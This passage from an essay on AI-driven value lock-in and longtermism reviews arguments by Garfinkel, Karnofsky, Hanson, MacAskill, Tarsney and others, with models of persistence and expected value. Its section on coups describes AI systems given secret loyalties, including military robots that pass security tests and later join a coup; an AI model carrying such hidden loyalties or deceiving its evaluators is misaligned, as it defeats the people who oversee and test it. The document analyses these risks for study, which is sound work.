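Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for estimating the chance of lock-in. Karnofsky pointed out that if digital people (minds that run as software) lived much faster than humans, a great deal of "time" could pass before the end of this century. Suppose the chance of lock-in is 0.1% per year of history at its present speed, and AI makes history run twenty times faster. Fifty calendar years would then contain 1,000 years' worth of events, and the chance of lock-in within them would be 63% instead of 5%. For this to happen, politics would have to speed up along with research, but it may speed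 up much less while humans still negotiate treaties, vote and command armies.

### Whether competition would end

Like Finnveden and colleagues, Karnofsky thought technology could remove most of the things that have kept societies changing. He was less sure about competition between societies, because governments run by digital people could still attack one another. He suggested several ways in which it might stop:

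- AI that automates research could turn a developer's lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of scientific progress, so that power on Earth ended up in one place.
- The major powers, aware of this danger, could divide the galaxy between them and commit to leaving each other alone.
- Settlements in space might turn out to be easier to defend than to attack.

If competition continued, the future might still be predictable. Karnofsky imagined a galaxy filled by the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings, because they had won. He contrasted this with a future in which governments lock in whatever they choose, and with one that stays open, perhaps because people deliberately protect diversity. He wrote that he was "far from confident" in his thinking. But the competitive case shows that the anarchy Garfinkel describes, in which no group can choose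 the outcome, does not guarantee continued change.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) was more sceptical that one power would take over. He argued that immortality would not be enough for this, since biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Immortality would not keep values stable either, because firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values, and software, which in principle lasts forever, "consistently rots". On his account, permanent values would therefore require a power that both keeps its values stable and conquers the world. The only scenario that seemed to him even remotely capable of producing such a power was a sudden leap by a single AI system, which he had long doubted would happen.

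Garfinkel's examples of changing values are not very strong evidence against *AGI and Lock-In*. Nations can't consult exact copies of their founders, and software often stops working because people have changed the machines and programs around it. An institution that kept its original AI systems and controlled its surroundings could avoid both problems. His doubt about conquest is harder to answer, because Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant institution and say little about how one would arise.

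Hanson conceded that competition might eventually make one set of values the most common. He guessed that values would converge much faster if people let a central authority regulate competition. He thought many people wanted this because they believed they already knew the best values and feared those values would lose. If he is right, the coordination that Garfinkel hoped might let humanity choose its future could also lock in mistaken values sooner than competition would.

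### Coups

A small group could gain a great deal of power without first conquering the world. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways to do this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, including military robots that pass security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to the best AI for weapons design, strategy and cyber attacks, and use it to increase their power until they could seize control. The authors think this could happen even in established democracies.

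Such a coup is a much more concrete danger than anything Garfinkel described in the 2020 interview, and it could come much earlier than a world government. It requires very capable AI and some way of making it obey, but it doesn't require keeping the AI's values stable for a million years. But a coup in one country would not by itself be lock-in, because the new regime would have foreign rivals and might fall to them, as many earlier dictatorships did. To make its rule permanent, it would need to outgrow the other powers, conquer them or reach a lasting agreement with them. A loyal AI army would at least keep it safe from mutiny, which would give it more time to try.

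### Chatbots and the narrowing of beliefs

Beliefs might also become fixed without anyone seizing power. Chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them to people and then learn them again from what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the model, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which pools everyone's opinions. People don't realise that the AI's opinion already includes their own, so they count the same evidence twice. The result depends on λ₁, the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂, the weight each person gives to the AI's. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, the estimates approach the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes confident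 of a false answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion work against this effect, but they leave open how these would interact with the feedback between people and the AI.

In the simulation, the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with views on four controversial topics, such as whether population decline will be good for future generations. The same model played an authority that could see all their views and broadcast a summary. Opinions on every topic converged towards one end of the scale. In the run on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people began divided, but after 200 rounds almost all held the same extreme view.

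The real conversations came from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The researchers picked out the concepts about morality, politics or religion and measured how varied they were. This variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4, but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times a newer version of a model replaced an older one, as the researchers had predicted. They then followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six of their measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two were statistically significant.

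Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, because something else may have changed at the same time as the models. They also acknowledge that a loss of diversity is a weaker condition than complete lock-in. They measured a narrowing of the topics and ideas in people's messages over about twelve months, which is not enough to show whether the narrowing would survive a new generation of users or a different way of training chatbots, let alone last for centuries. But the loop does not require AGI or anyone who intends to lock in beliefs, so if it is real, it has already begun.

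### Evidence from 2026

Garfinkel's "not soon" looks less secure than it did in 2018. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic has said its Claude models wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

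This makes a long, smooth path to AGI less likely, and it could make a short lead over rivals more valuable if the leader's AI speeds up its next round of research. It is weaker evidence that lock-in is near. Garfinkel's argument never depended on advanced AI being far away, and faster progress on technical tasks does not necessarily mean faster political change. Even if all of history ran twice as fast, a 0.1% annual chance of lock-in would double to 0.2%, raising the chance within 50 years from about 5% to about 10%.

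AI companies now disagree publicly about the handover of decisions that Garfinkel discussed in 2018. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a debate about whether humans should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Some people at Anthropic believed that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also argued for keeping humans in control, as The Straits Times reported.

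Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Castro distinguished between machines governing people and machines doing more of the work and analysis that people do now. AI that writes most of a company's code is doing the latter, and the company can still take the work back. But many such delegations might add up to the irreversible handover Garfinkel described, and a leader's promise to keep humans in charge does not show how to notice it in time.

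The dispute also shows that several companies are still competing, so no single developer has the dominance that locking in global values would probably require. Some important design choices are still easy to change. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. Garfinkel had suggested in 2020 that developers might settle on one way of building AI systems and never revisit it, but OpenAI has not done so with this document. However, OpenAI could make this change on its own, while its staff still controlled how the models were trained. Rules that AI systems enforced on their developers, or that rival states had agreed to and could not safely abandon, would be much harder to rewrite.

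## Whether people today could steer what gets locked in

Even if lock-in is possible and close, people alive now could steer it for the better only if the outcome could go either way, their actions could change it, and they could tell beforehand which changes would be improvements. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), distinguishes two reasons why they might fail. There may be nothing they can do that would improve the far future, even if they knew everything relevant, or there may be an action that would improve it but that they can't identify.

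Tarsney finds the second far more plausible. A person who knew the true chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's key people, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it. On this view, Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 was limited mainly by a lack of knowledge.

### Lasting influence and intended influence

In 2020, Garfinkel discussed the American founders and Confucius with Lempel and colleagues. Both influenced the distant future without getting all they wanted. The separation of powers has lasted, but the presidency has grown stronger than the founders intended. Confucius still has influence, but Garfinkel thought the world had changed so much that it was unclear how to apply Confucius's teaching to it at all.

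Even what people intend to lock in may turn out to be bad. The founders wrote protections for slavery into the US Constitution, and if they had been able to make the whole document permanent, those protections would have become permanent too.

William MacAskill takes a more hopeful view of the American founders in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years and gained power. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence, and AI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the very long-term future in a direction they would have preferred. But they could not have foreseen this, and it would depend on what people do with AI now. The founders would therefore have had a great deal of influence but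 much less leverage in Garfinkel's sense.

Lempel offered a more modest example of deliberate early work. In the 1970s, scientists met to agree on ethical rules for genetic engineering before the technology had much effect. Some of their norms have lasted, though Lempel thought some were out of date and that they failed to cover certain dangerous experiments. He found it hard to say how much the effort had helped. The scientists at least foresaw a problem and shaped how their field dealt with it, but their influence has spanned only decades, which is far too short a period to settle Garfinkel's doubt.

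### Whether the outcome is open

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill rates a possible change by multiplying its significance, persistence and contingency. He argues that many moral changes have been contingent, and that whichever culture becomes dominant tends to entrench itself. One of his examples is the Hundred Schools of Thought, when Confucianism competed with other Chinese philosophies. He compares the philosophical culture of the time to molten glass, which could have taken many shapes before it set.

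MacAskill believes that our age is similarly malleable. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that he never gives a measure of this and that he elsewhere describes modern culture as homogeneous. The objection is fair, because historians can tell that a period was open from what came afterwards, which people living through it can't yet see.

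The argument for contingency also makes it harder to know what to aim for, because we have less reason to trust our values if they could easily have been different. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now regard the result as moral progress. He concluded that we are probably very far from the moral truth and should not lock in present Western values.

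His 2025 essay answers people who think that our effects on the far future eventually "wash out", unless we prevent extinction. An effect counts against this view if it passes three tests:

- History could easily have gone differently, so that the effect never occurred.
- The effect can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- It changes how good we should expect even the very distant future to be.

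Most of the essay is about the second test, where MacAskill addresses the shortage of historical precedents that troubled Garfinkel. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles in one slot. Constant change in the past is therefore compatible with a stable future. The comparison doesn't show that history will settle, and for that MacAskill relies on the same kinds of technology as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

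On the first test, he answers Garfinkel's doubt that many important things could go either way. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that first acquire them could keep them indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, while an auction would favour the richest. The reader of Garfinkel's talk who contrasted AI with the wheel had made a similar point about AI designs, but concluded only that action now could "in principle" influence what future systems look like.

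The third test gets the least support. MacAskill argues that the sort of people who become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths, and so more likely to do terrible things with permanent power. This is a good reason to think one direction is worse. He also expects it to matter whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence, but he doesn't say which would be better. He leaves what to do about this to a later essay, so this one does little to show what someone in the position of the man in 1780 could have done.

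MacAskill argues against people who say they can judge whether preventing extinction is good but can't judge anything subtler. If humans died out, he thinks another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of space. Preventing human extinction therefore mostly affects who lives here, and someone who favours it must think the replacements would not be much better than humans. If they were equally good, preventing extinction would still be worthwhile, but perhaps 75% less valuable than it first seems. Opposing an AI takeover because of its long-term effects requires the stronger judgement that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans. MacAskill sees no strong reason why we could compare humans with AI systems but not an American-led future with a Chinese-led one.

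This challenges anyone who accepts the first kind of comparison but rejects the second. It is less of a challenge to Garfinkel, who was willing to say that losing democracy would be bad but lacked a clear account of how anyone could prevent it.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden and colleagues are more cautious about how open the future is. They write that most people might reach fairly similar views about what is good if they thought long enough. They also allow that one could reasonably argue that humanity will probably go extinct within a million years, or that evolution will drive intelligent life towards maximal reproduction.

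People today would have less influence over which values last if reflection or competition decides the outcome. If reflection leads everyone to the same values, the values people start with hardly matter, unless somebody locks them in before the reflection is finished. If competition always favours the fastest reproducers, a choice of values will last only if someone also ends the competition.

### How later events can cancel an early effect

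Tarsney built a model of how quickly early influence fades. In it, a philanthropist can spend $1 million either on health programmes in poor countries or on something that raises, by a small amount *p*, the probability that the world is in a better state 1,000 years from now. The health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. In his main example, the better state is that civilisation still exists.

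After those 1,000 years, events unforeseeable today may cancel the difference. A catastrophe could destroy a civilisation that the philanthropist had helped to save. Or a new civilisation could arise where the old one had died out, so the world would have reached the better state without the philanthropist's help. The key parameter, *r*, is the expected number of such events per year, counting both kinds. The chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), the same kind of decay as the half-lives of states.

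If people never leave the Solar System, the expected value of the long-term grant is

*p* × *v* × ∫ e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *v* is the value per year of being in the better state and the integral runs over 500 million years, roughly the earliest time at which the Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. Unless *r* is tiny, this comes to about *pv*/*r*. A second version of the model has people settling space at a tenth of the speed of light, so that the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time.

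To estimate *p*, Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chances of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked only on that for 1,000 years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets *v* at six billion years of healthy life per year, about what the world's population lives today. The table gives the value of the long-term grant as a multiple of the health grant.

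| One cancelling event every | People stay on Earth | People settle space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The long-term grant is the better choice if cancelling events come less often than about once in 7,400 years with space settlement, or once in 83 million years without it. Tarsney chose cautious inputs for these estimates. If the grant instead raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the Solar System eventually supported a hundred times as much value as today, the grant would be the better choice even without space settlement, as long as cancelling events came less often than about once in 170 years.

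Tarsney intends the model to cover attempts to improve institutions and values too, with different numbers for *p*, *v* and *r*. Lock-in would make *r* very small, but only if the bad outcome is as durable as the good one. If a country with a bad constitution would have adopted a good one within a century anyway, adopting it early makes little difference to the far future.

The case for AI-enforced institutions is therefore mostly about *r*. Garfinkel's question about steering is mostly about *p*, so a small *r* doesn't settle that question. In the Earth-bound version with Tarsney's cautious inputs, the long-term grant would be worth only six times the health grant even if *r* were zero and nothing ever cancelled the effect. *p* can also be negative, because it is a difference between two probabilities. Someone who backs the wrong side in a lock-in makes the future worse for as long as backing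 the right side would have improved it.

Tarsney also finds that the long-term option does much better when we are unsure of the inputs, but often because of a small chance of an enormous benefit. In his conservative picture of space settlement, an average star supports 300 million people. In another, machines around each star run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives. Even if someone gives the second picture only a one-in-a-billion chance, it contributes over a million times as much expected value as the first. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds up well for people willing to act on such tiny probabilities. For others, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

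In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad is more doubtful that most choices have large long-term effects. He cites persistence studies, an academic field that looks for lasting effects of past events, in support. Very large effects may then be so improbable that they add almost nothing to an action's expected value. In his example, an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the value of saving ten lives. The chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is then below one in a million. He adds that possible good and bad effects may cancel out in our estimates, and that people may never think of the option that would do the most good.

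Thorstad allows exceptions. The Space Guard Survey, an American programme that began in the 1990s, found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. He calculates that, on most estimates of how many people could live in the future, it cost a fraction of a penny per expected life saved. But people trying to shape a future constitution for AI lack two advantages that astronomers had. Astronomers could estimate how often such asteroids strike, and they didn't need a theory of good government to know that a collision would be bad.

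MacAskill's reply applies to Garfinkel's evidence from persistence studies, because that evidence comes from a world without the technology that might make institutions permanent. The other two difficulties would remain even if that technology worked perfectly.

### Keeping the choice open

People may be able to prevent a bad lock-in without knowing which values are best. MacAskill gives this answer in *What We Owe the Future*. In a passage that *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes, he writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push towards values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", but that eliminating the risk of lock-in would be even better. His ideal is a "long reflection", perhaps lasting many centuries, in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. In the meantime,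 he would protect free speech and encourage political experiments.

Waiting is risky because somebody else may lock in something bad first. Suppose there are two possible futures, the better one worth +*V* and the worse one −*V*. People today would pick the better one with probability *a*, and later generations with probability *b*. Choosing now has an expected value of (2*a* − 1)*V*. If there is a chance *x* that someone imposes the worse future during the wait, waiting has an expected value of (1 − *x*)(2*b* − 1)*V* − *xV*. With *a* = 0.51 and *b* = 0.6, waiting is better as long as *x* is below 15%.

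Someone can argue for waiting while knowing almost nothing about which future is better, as long as they believe that later generations will be better judges and that the danger in the meantime is small enough to justify waiting.

Keeping *x* small may itself require something permanent. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", since people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests that it could be good for an institution to change only through a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Finnveden and colleagues warn that building such an institution might require some of the same methods as locking in specific values, and that its designers would have to leave out anything that blocked progress.

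The American founders tried something like this on a small scale when they included a procedure for amending the Constitution. Later generations used it to abolish slavery, so the founders' mistake did not become permanent. But that amendment came only after a civil war, and the procedure did not prevent unplanned changes, such as the presidency gaining much of its power without an amendment.

Choosing a procedure is easier than choosing values, because people who disagree about almost everything else may still agree to vote. But some of the original difficulty remains, because a body strong enough to protect a long reflection could also use its power to end it. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill overlooks this danger. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past. If he is right, a long reflection might produce less moral improvement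 than its supporters hope, which would bring *b* closer to *a* in the calculation above.

Advanced AI also makes it harder to say what counts as an endorsed change. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill predicts that most future beings will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. A government that had designed its voters could then hold honest elections forever without losing one. To prevent this, people drafting a constitution would have to decide who may create voters and how far anyone may shape what those voters want. They would have to do this before the technology arrived, when they would know about as little of the future society as the founders knew of ours.
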